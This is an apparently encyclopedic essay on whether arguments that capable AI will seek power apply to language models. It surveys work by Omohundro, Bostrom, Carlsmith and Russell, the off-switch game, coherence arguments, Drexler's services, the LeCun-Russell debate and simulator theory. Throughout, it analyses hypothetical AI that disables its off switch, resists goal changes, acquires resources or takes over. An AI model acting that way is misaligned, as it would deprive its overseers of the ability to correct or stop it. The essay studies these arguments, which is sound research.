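# The objection that power-seeking arguments describe utility maximizers, not language models

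## The power-seeking argument and the systems it is applied to

According to the power-seeking argument in AI safety, a capable AI system with a goal would tend to gather resources, resist shutdown and keep anything else that helps it reach the goal, even if nobody designed it to do so. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the best-known early versions of the argument between 2008 and 2014. They had in mind an idealized agent that always picks the action that scores best by one fixed standard. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to predict text. Between 2020 and 2023, several researchers objected that a text predictor is not such an idealized agent, so the argument does not apply to it.

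If the objection is right, the power-seeking argument could be wrong, or it could be sound but apply to systems other than language models. To tell which, we need a fairly exact statement of the argument.

### The argument as a conditional

According to the power-seeking argument, if a capable system chooses its actions by how well they serve a lasting goal, it will tend to seek power, because power serves most goals. The antecedent is that the system is capable and chooses its actions this way. The inference from the antecedent to power-seeking relies on the claim that power serves most goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument in a sentence about what "a sufficiently goal-directed agent" will tend to do, where "goal-directed" expresses the condition on how the system chooses its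 actions.

Power here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Money, computing power, access to accounts and staying switched on all count. The claim that power serves most goals is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals (the things they value for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same means. For example, a system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paperclips can both do more with more money, and neither can pursue its goal once someone unplugs it.

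The strictest version of the antecedent says that the system is an expected-utility maximizer. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the outcomes it might have, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × u(o)

A maximizer takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that treating an agent as a maximizer is an assumption about how it chooses means to its ends, and is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. He calls this assumption substantive and is sceptical of one common defence of it, the coherence argument, which holds that an agent that avoids exploitable choices must act as if it maximizes expected utility.

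The argument can also start from a weaker assumption than utility maximization. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) requires only "agentic planning", which means that the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He says that he does not assume the system maximizes expected utility, has an explicitly represented objective, or plans in all circumstances. It only has to behave enough like a planner that treating it as one yields correct predictions.

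A language model could meet Carlsmith's looser condition without maximizing expected utility. Showing that language models do not maximize expected utility therefore answers the strict version of the argument but not Carlsmith's.

### The coffee robot

The usual illustration comes from *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016). A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it cannot deliver the coffee if it is switched off.

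Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it arrives. It can disable the switch, which removes that risk but loses it 0.02 points (for a little time and battery, say).

- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.
- Disabling the switch is worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

A maximizer disables the switch. It would do so even if this reduced its utility, provided the loss was less than 0.10, which is the chance of shutdown (0.10) times the value of the coffee (1). The calculation is the same for a parcel or a cancer drug with a value of 1, which makes this a small example of instrumental convergence.

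*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives the formal version of the argument. A robot can act at once, bypassing human oversight, for a utility of U; switch itself off, for a utility of 0; or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. If the robot treats the person's decision as a random event, with probability p of permission, then waiting has an expected utility of pU + (1 − p) × 0. This is never more than the larger of U and 0, so the robot never gains by waiting.

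The calculation predicts the robot's behaviour only if the robot chooses by it, or acts as though it did. A second robot might play back a recorded route to the kitchen, with no way of changing it. Its chance of shutdown is also 10%, and disabling the switch would also raise its expected deliveries. But it leaves the switch alone because, unlike the first robot, it does not select actions for their effect on deliveries.

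### How developers make a language model

Which of these robots a language model resembles depends partly on how it was made. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the science, describes this process in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "she put the kettle on the", a good predictor assigns a high probability to "stove" and a very low one to "parliament". An algorithm then adjusts the network's connections to raise the probability of the token that actually came next,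 and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Pretraining does not reward a model for its effects on the world. The model predicts text that already exists, so its predictions cannot change how the text continues. The objectors start from this fact, which does distinguish the model from the coffee robot, whose reward depends on what happens after it acts.

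A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions, as a quiz would. To make it more useful, developers fine-tune it, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make rewarded outputs more likely and penalized ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects human raters' preferences.

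Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The reward now has little to do with how closely an output resembles human writing. Training can favour successful behaviour without producing a system that has success as its goal, so it does not follow that the trained model picks its outputs because they work. Still, it is no longer accurate to say that such a model was only trained to predict text.

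In the last step, developers put the model to use by wrapping it in software, known as scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser, or control of a computer. The user states an objective in ordinary language. The model drafts a plan, the software carries out a step and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. Tarsney thinks that present-day language models are not particularly agentic on their own but can be parts of larger systems that are. The report similarly distinguishes models from systems. It describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and other components.

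That distinction matters for the antecedent because "the AI" in the power-seeking argument could mean either the network or the loop around it. The network produces one token at a time and may have no lasting goal, while the loop keeps returning to the same task for hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites existing agents with a high degree of goal-directed autonomy, some of which earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. These agents are stronger evidence for the antecedent than for the inference, because an agent whose owner tells it to pay for its own servers has not arrived at self-preservation as a means to some other end.

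According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A description of language models that covers only pretraining therefore omits much of what has driven their recent progress.

### Three objections

Critics can object to the power-seeking argument in three ways. They can deny that language models pursue goals in the sense the argument assumes. They can deny that a system that pursues goals will therefore seek power. Or they can accept both claims and argue that the resulting power-seeking would be too mild to be catastrophic. People often treat these objections as one, although they require different evidence.

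One version of the objection is that the argument's antecedent is false because the systems it is applied to have no desires or goals. Before setting this worry aside, Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an intelligent machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of those things, or wanting anything at all. Most technology performs tasks without desires, and it is not obvious that clever technology must be different. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also notes that many of the arguments assume agents that have goals and optimize for them. He says this assumption may not hold, but does not press the point.

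On the strongest version of the objection, a language model never chooses actions by their outcomes. On weaker versions, it does so only for a single task and retains nothing afterwards, or does so only occasionally. Carlsmith's argument already allows for intermittent planning, so a model that sometimes behaves like a mere text predictor can still meet its conditions. Only evidence about what training produces and how trained systems behave can settle how much of the objection is true.

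Gallow and Thorstad both focus on arguing that power being useful to most agents does not imply that most agents will pursue it. Bostrom's well-known statement of instrumental convergence joins these two claims with the word "implying". Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational for this agent because either would delay the milk.

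Thorstad argues that agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, suppose the coffee robot counts tampering with the switch as a loss of 0.10. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.88 and leaving it alone is worth 0.90, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the chance of shutdown rises above 12%, the robot disables the switch. Other values block the inference only when they have enough weight, and decision theory can't be used to determine how much weight they will have in a real system, because that depends on training.

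Uncertainty about the goal can also reverse the result. Suppose the robot cares about the person's good, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the coffee will help (worth 1) and a 10% chance that it will do harm (worth −1). Suppose the person presses the switch exactly when the coffee would do harm. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90, as before, but disabling it is now worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.78. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot has a positive incentive to keep its off switch working if it is unsure what the person wants and expects the person to choose well. The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more confident or the person less reliable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

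None of this refutes the inference. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of prospects. He shows that, under four precise definitions of "larger," an expected-utility maximizer with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. But he also proves that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts the choice.

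An example with ten possible outcomes shows why. Suppose an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome, and then one of the other nine is drawn at random. The second lets it pick a favourite, which gets a probability of 1/4 while the others get 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes does better with the first option, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees success, while picking a favourite gives it an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance rather than 1/9. So we can't predict which option an agent will take without knowing which outcomes it wants.

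**The conclusion is too weak.** A robot that disables one switch has sought power without endangering humanity. The missing claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue something like power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that agents would seek some power does not establish this. Most people want to be paid each month, but few rob banks, and very few seek control of the world.

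Carlsmith's full argument has further steps. As Thorstad lays it out, the argument requires that people be able to build powerful agentic systems by 2070 and have strong incentives to do so. It also requires that aligned systems, which pursue what their makers intend, be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Finally, the power-seeking of some misaligned systems must grow until humanity loses control altogether, and that loss must be an existential catastrophe. A critic can reject any of these steps and still accept the conditional.

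Tarsney adds that one agent can have power in his sense without taking any away from others. If a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He expects instrumental convergence to predict the most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and rather little about agents in a world with many others, where seizing power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

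### What a false antecedent leaves open

The objection about language models appears to belong to the first of these kinds. Even if it succeeds completely, and no language model satisfies even the loose antecedent, it doesn't refute the conditional, since "if A, then B" can be true when A is false. B could still be true as well, though it would have lost one argument in its favour.

A third robot has no goals and imitates recordings of human operators who once steered it by remote control. Some of those operators disabled the off switch to avoid interruptions. The robot will sometimes disable it too, without any calculation about coffee. Carlsmith mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that an AI values power for its own sake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that someone might instruct a system to undermine human control. To show that language models will not seek power,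 a critic would have to address these possibilities separately.

The antecedent describes particular systems at a particular time, so whether it is true can also change. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. They hold that this does not disconfirm the theoretical argument, since the behaviour it predicts may appear only at untested levels of capability. That reasoning is fair, but it also means that the weak results lend the argument little support, and that anyone who applies the argument to a future model still has to show that the model will be the kind of agent it describes.

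## 2008–2019: why advanced AI was modelled as a utility maximizer, and who objected

In 2008 nobody knew how an advanced AI system would work, and the people who worried about such systems wanted conclusions that would hold for any design. The expected-utility maximizer suited them because it specifies how an agent chooses its means but leaves open the agent's goals, its hardware and how it was built.

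### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's theses

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, presented at a conference in 2008) argued that advanced AI systems "of any design" would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A goal-seeking system would try to understand and improve itself. It would turn its vague goals into an explicit utility function and guard that function, because a book-loving agent altered to burn books would act against its original values. It would also protect itself and acquire resources.

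His main example, in the talk whose transcript appeared as *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), was a chess robot. The robot will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess once unplugged. It will also try to steal resources, break into other machines and copy itself.

Omohundro thought it made no difference whether an intelligent system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. But he defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition therefore already assumes the goal pursuit that the power-seeking argument depends on, and it excludes a clever system that isn't trying to accomplish anything. Language models are neural networks, but his claim covers them only if they also meet this definition, so it doesn't answer the later objection.

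Chess programs are a useful check on Omohundro's argument. They have played far better than any human for many years, and they don't resist being switched off or break into other machines. They search through board positions, which don't include the off switch. Omohundro could fairly answer that he meant systems able to model themselves and the future effects of their actions, but then his argument depends on that ability rather than skill at chess.

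The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form. He defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most agents would have reason to pursue the same means, of which Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

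Bostrom meant the instrumental convergence thesis to help predict an agent's behavior when we know little about its goals. If we know that designers succeeded in giving an agent a certain goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If we know that the agent is a close copy of a human mind, we can expect roughly human motives. When we know neither, we can still ask what would help with nearly any goal. The answer becomes a better guide as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to see what would help. Language models fit this scheme awkwardly. They aren't copies of anyone's brain, but they learn from human writing, so human motives may predict their behavior better than they would predict a paperclip maker's.

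Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition already includes much of what the power-seeking argument assumes about a system. A system could be excellent at prediction but make little use of it for planning.

He was more guarded than Omohundro in other respects. He disliked the word "drive" because someone can have a reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He described cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for instance to become a partner others can trust in a bargain. He also allowed that gathering resources might not be worthwhile for an agent with equally strong rivals.

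Modest goals did not reassure him. A maximizer that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use spare resources to count them again. Suppose it is 99% sure of the count, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The next recount is worth 0.009 and the one after that 0.0009. As long as recounting has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it keeps counting and wants more resources to count with. An agent that stopped at "sure enough" would not behave this way, so the example depends on the agent being a strict maximizer.

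### The coherence argument

Omohundro used the coherence argument, which he took from economics, to explain why we should expect an advanced system to be a maximizer. To use his example cities, suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It starts in Chicago with $300 and will pay $1 for any move to a city it prefers.

- It pays $1 to go from Chicago to New York.
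- It pays $1 to go from New York to Memphis.
- It pays $1 to go from Memphis to Chicago.

The agent is back where it started with $297. After a hundred rounds it has no money left, and it never made a trade that looked bad to it at the time. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits such an agent, because the numbers would have to satisfy

u(Memphis) > u(New York) > u(Chicago) > u(Memphis),

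which would make u(Memphis) greater than itself. An agent that ranks the cities by fixed numbers can't fall into this loop.

The general result goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of Memphis and a 70% chance of Chicago. The agent must satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** it can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent.
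- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one it prefers.

If all four hold, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These few numbers then determine its choices among infinitely many lotteries.

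Omohundro added an account of how agents would come to satisfy these conditions. Rivals take money from irrational agents, so markets push people towards rational behaviour, and natural selection does something similar to animals. But these pressures correct only the mistakes that a competitor is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could look for every possible weakness in itself and repair those that didn't take too many resources to fix. He thought that, in the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

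Bostrom put much less weight on the coherence argument. He discussed bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose beliefs violate the rules of probability, but did not think they gave an agent a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency, because it could adopt a policy against betting or might never meet a clever bookmaker. His convergence thesis assumes an agent that is good at finding means to its ends, and does not depend on the coherence argument. People can be good at this even though their preferences are fairly inconsistent.

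### Can coherence predict behaviour?

The best-known criticism came in 2018 from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He accepted that an agent much smarter than us should look coherent to us, since it could find any exploitable failure that we could find. He denied that this tells us what it will do. Take any policy, which is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next, and define a utility function over whole histories:

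U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it earns less. So the policy maximizes U, whatever it is.

The robot that plays back a recorded route to the kitchen gets 1 from U for each step at which it does what the recording dictates, so it earns 10 over ten steps. If it tampered with its off switch at the fourth step, it would earn at most 9. It loses no points if someone switches it off, because it then does nothing, and we can count doing nothing as its policy in that situation. A machine with no interest in anything can therefore be described as a perfect maximizer of a utility function that gives it no reason to seek power.

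The claim that a system maximizes expected utility can therefore mean two things. If utility may depend on the entire history, including the agent's own actions, the claim is true of every system and predicts nothing. When utility depends only on certain outcomes, such as whether the coffee arrives, the claim rules out much possible behaviour, and the agent starts to have a reason to stay switched on. The coherence argument doesn't show that a system that fits the first reading also fits the second. Even the traveller in the money pump might like going round in circles and be paying $3 for the trip.

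One reply is that nobody had utility functions like U in mind. Developers often select systems for the results they achieve, and a system that spent its effort going round in circles would score badly. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on how developers train systems, not on the theorem. It is also compatible with Shah's essay, in which he argued only against the claim that intelligence implies goal-directedness, and not against the separate claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents.

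Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker version of the original argument. She claimed that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, not that coherence logically implies such behaviour. By goal-directed behaviour she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An agent that cares about some outcomes but pursues them inconsistently loses something it cares about, so it has a reason to become more consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's logical point that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, then considers how an agent would change as it became more coherent. However, the force does not act on a system that has no preferences about outcomes, because such a system loses nothing by being inconsistent.

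The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubts that the pressure toward coherence prevails even where it exists. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" (Sohl-Dickstein 2023) holds that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently. He argues that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. This argument is no more conclusive than Omohundro's. A more complex and intelligent system has more ways to be inconsistent but also more ways to notice its inconsistencies, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

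In 2023 two philosophers, Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales, objected to an earlier step in the argument. Thornley argued that the theorems people cite show only that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The claim that an agent violating those conditions will be exploited and waste resources needs a separate argument. He thinks that argument fails for completeness, the condition that the agent can compare any two options.

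The kind of agent he has in mind might have no preference between a week in Memphis and a week in New York. It would prefer Memphis plus $1 to Memphis alone, but still have no preference between Memphis plus $1 and New York. Many people feel this way about two careers, where a small raise in one doesn't settle the choice. No utility function fits these preferences, because New York would need the same utility as both Memphis and Memphis plus $1, even though the agent prefers the trip with the extra dollar.

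This agent might swap Memphis plus $1 for New York, then swap New York for plain Memphis, and end up a dollar short. It can prevent this by never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap and avoids the loss without becoming an expected-utility maximizer.

Bales also concluded that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails, although he thought the way it fails is instructive about how to model advanced AI. The Memphis example supports these criticisms, since it shows that agents other than maximizers can avoid sure losses. But the criticisms don't apply to Carlsmith's looser condition, because an agent with incomplete preferences can still make plans to deliver the coffee.

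### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought researchers were wrong to start from the rational, utility-directed agent. He noted that this agent began as an idealized model of human decision makers, and he found the AI systems of his day quite unlike minds. He suggested thinking of AI systems instead as products of research and development that perform tasks for people.

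Drexler called such systems services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. One service might translate contracts and another design circuits, each with superhuman skill. The collection as a whole is general because it can develop a new service whenever a new task comes up. According to the slides for Drexler (2019), *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role of the "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

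Drexler and Omohundro also differ on self-improvement. Omohundro describes an agent that improves itself while protecting its goals. Drexler treats research and development as another set of tasks to automate. In his account, AI can speed up AI development without any single system rewriting itself or having a goal to preserve.

The bounds achieve some of what he wants. A service that must translate a contract by noon gains nothing from running into the evening, and it has little use for a second data centre. But fetching one cup of coffee is also a bounded task, and the coffee robot still disables its off switch. A deadline shortens the period during which a system has reason to resist shutdown, but it removes the reason only if the system treats its limits as part of the task, which again depends on how its developers built it.

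Drexler did not rule out agents either. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, he described them as useful products that provide various services. The power-seeking argument applies to those products if they meet its conditions. In his model, then, superhuman ability need not be a single agent with one goal, and customers and companies decide whether it is. In 2023 he judged that his model fitted the new world of language models quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

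### LeCun and Russell

In 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence no more produces such a drive than horns do. Several prominent researchers argued about the piece in the comments under LeCun's Facebook post, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote.

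Stuart Russell answered with the coffee robot, this time modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards. In Russell's MDP, the robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button carries no penalty, so the robot's best policy is to press it. Russell said that nobody could address the point because "it's a simple mathematical observation".

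Zador questioned whether this was the optimal solution, since a robot that attacks people risks retaliation. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly the natural choice. Russell replied that he had only said what was optimal in the MDP as he defined it.

Both have a point. Russell's "however small" holds only because pressing the button is free, and the retaliation Zador had in mind would be a cost. But Russell had set out to refute the claim that self-protection requires a built-in drive, and for that a single clear case is enough. The MDP can't tell us whether anyone will build a robot that values coffee and nothing else, and LeCun directed most of his reply at that question. He numbered his points:

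1. The robot's instinct for self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
3. Only someone rather incompetent would leave out a way to add new terms later, as education and laws do for people.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
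5. Given similar computing power, a second machine built only to neutralize the first will win, because specialized machines beat general ones.

On the first point, the inference holds, but only for a limited time. That limit could fail if the robot, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, kept checking that the coffee had really arrived. The points about physics and defensive machines concern whether a power-seeking machine would win. Zador liked the idea of protector robots, while Russell found it terrifying.

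LeCun relied mainly on safeguards. He argued that a large enough penalty for pressing the button would stop the robot from pressing it. But Zador had mentioned that a powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. The penalty wouldn't cover that, and Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. The designers could add a penalty for that as well. LeCun compared the safeguards to brakes, which no sensible carmaker leaves out. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies would have strong incentives to sell systems before getting it right.

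LeCun proposed correcting omissions as they appear. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because people had changed the objective when bad side effects emerged.

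Facebook's ranking software did not resist the change, but Bostrom argued that a capable maximizer would have reason to preserve its final goals. A robot that values only coffee would expect less coffee if its values changed, so it would have the same sort of reason to block the update as to block its off switch. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who tried to mediate, raised a version of this worry, suggesting that future systems might foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives. Bengio was not convinced, because the learned critics that researchers already use for similar purposes tend to be biased.

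LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, citing orangutans, which aren't social and don't try to dominate one another. That may be true of animals, but the strength of a maximizer's subgoal of avoiding shutdown depends on how likely shutdown is and how much the maximizer would lose by it.

By the end, the participants agreed on more than their tone suggests. LeCun suggested they all accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that has bad objectives, cannot be modified to have better ones, and is powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not.

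### LeCun's objection and the one about language models

Late in the exchange, Russell said that the argument covers any system that works by optimizing a fixed, known objective, which he took to include nearly all AI at the time. LeCun replied that these systems don't meet that condition, because developers train them in advance to optimize an objective and the systems then carry out their task without regard to it. The later objection about language models uses the same distinction between what training optimizes and what the trained system does.

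LeCun, though, saw this as a limitation for engineers to overcome. He complained that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that is driven by an objective and can find new strategies for achieving it in the real world. He expected such machines to need a partly trainable objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave.

He has kept to this view. In 2023 he argued, including in a public debate against Bengio in Toronto, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. By then he was promoting what he calls objective-driven AI, in which a system uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions and picks the ones that best satisfy its objectives. Some of those objectives are guardrails, which the system has to satisfy whatever its task. He regards text prediction as the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and after leaving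 Meta (formerly Facebook), he founded a company to pursue the alternative.

Someone who calls a language model a simulator of many characters is denying that the model has an objective of its own from which to make Russell's calculation. LeCun wants the machine to make that calculation, with the right terms included. Evidence that language models don't pursue goals would support the first position but not LeCun's, because the machine he proposes is designed to plan in order to satisfy objectives, as the power-seeking argument assumes. Whether it would seek power then depends on whether its guardrails cover the force field as well as the button.

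## 2020–2022: language models described as predictors and simulators

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable strengths of the connections in its network. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could write stories, hold a conversation, play chess (not very well) and write programs from informal instructions. GPT-3 was the first system that showed signs of general ability without having an obvious goal, unlike the goal-pursuing systems Omohundro and Bostrom had written about.

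In July 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. His piece appeared in Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of short pieces by nine philosophers. He called GPT-3 "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or perhaps an engine that drives them, and said that we should perhaps assess the systems it drives for agency. The power-seeking argument could therefore still apply to those systems even if it doesn't apply to GPT-3.

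Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, gave an example in the same collection. If the prompt (the text a user gives the model to continue) introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 calls itself Sarah and praises science. If the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it calls itself Bob and criticizes science. Askell attributed this to the training data, which came from many different agents. GPT-3's apparent preferences depended on the prompt, unlike those of an expected-utility maximizer, which ranks outcomes the same way in every situation.

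On LessWrong, a forum where people had long debated the theory of AI risk, a user posted the question *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*. The user kept reading about an AI's goals, utility function and capacity to deceive, but could find none of these in GPT-3. They didn't claim that such a system could never have goals, but thought somebody would have to demonstrate that it did before the formal work applied.

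One reply was that much of the work did apply, because GPT-3 was far too stupid to do what the theory warned about and the purpose of AI safety is to prepare for smarter systems. That is a fair point, but a smarter language model would still be a predictor, so the argument also needs a reason to expect danger from prediction itself. The reason given came from the study of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. Another comment compared GPT-3 to evolution, which has no aims but can still surprise a breeder who selects hens for egg production and gets ones that kill their cage mates.

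### Simulator and simulacrum

The fullest treatment came in September 2022 with *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus worked on at the AI safety company Conjecture. It was partly a belated answer to the forum question. janus held that much of the earlier work was relevant to GPT, but that some of that work's assumptions did not hold for GPT. "GPT" here means any model of this type trained on next-token prediction, without later fine-tuning.

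The essay compares the trained network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern the pen of a student who fails an exam and the pen of one who passes, but we attribute knowledge of the material, or the lack of it, to the students. In the same way, janus argues, goals and beliefs belong to the characters and processes in the generated text, which the essay calls simulacra. It calls the network that generates them the simulator.

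Suppose GPT continues a story in which a landlord demands the rent and a tenant invents excuses. The same network writes both the landlord's plans to get the money and the tenant's plans to keep it, and it makes each character's success only as likely as it usually is in such stories. It may write a scene in which the landlord's scheme fails because of his arrogance, since stories often go that way. If the next chapter moves to another town, the network writes different characters instead.

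The essay's example of an agent is AlphaGo, a Go program whose developers trained it to win. The trained system is itself the player that tries to win. The older theory assumed that the policy and the agent were the same thing, but GPT's trained network is distinct from the agents that appear in its text. As janus points out, nobody had ever argued that the policy and the agent must be the same, though this tends to be true for systems trained like AlphaGo.

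This gap leads to the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own capability. The thesis follows from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis about intelligence and final goals and the assumption that agents are in principle predictable.

Under this thesis, a model trained to predict chess games between players of all skill levels has to predict both beginners' blunders and champions' combinations. As its training loss falls, it gets better at predicting both, so training doesn't push the simulated players towards better chess. Training doesn't push the network towards wanting to win either, because half the moves it predicts are White's and half are Black's, and both sides are trying to win.

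The thesis is only partly reassuring. It separates the predictor from the goals of its characters, but the predictor could still simulate a character that is determined to gain power and very good at doing so, and better models can simulate more skilled characters. The essay mentions the Decision Transformer, a model trained only to predict how records of an agent's moves continue, where each move is labelled with the score that followed. When asked to continue a record labelled with a high score, it tends to produce moves that earn one.

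*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) restated these ideas for an academic audience and added a stronger claim, the simulator hypothesis, which holds that with enough optimization, a text predictor will simulate the causal processes that produced the text, including the thinking of people in a recorded conversation. Critics of the simulator view doubt such claims about a network's inner workings. The prediction orthogonality thesis does not depend on them, because it concerns which agents can appear in the text, however the network produces it.

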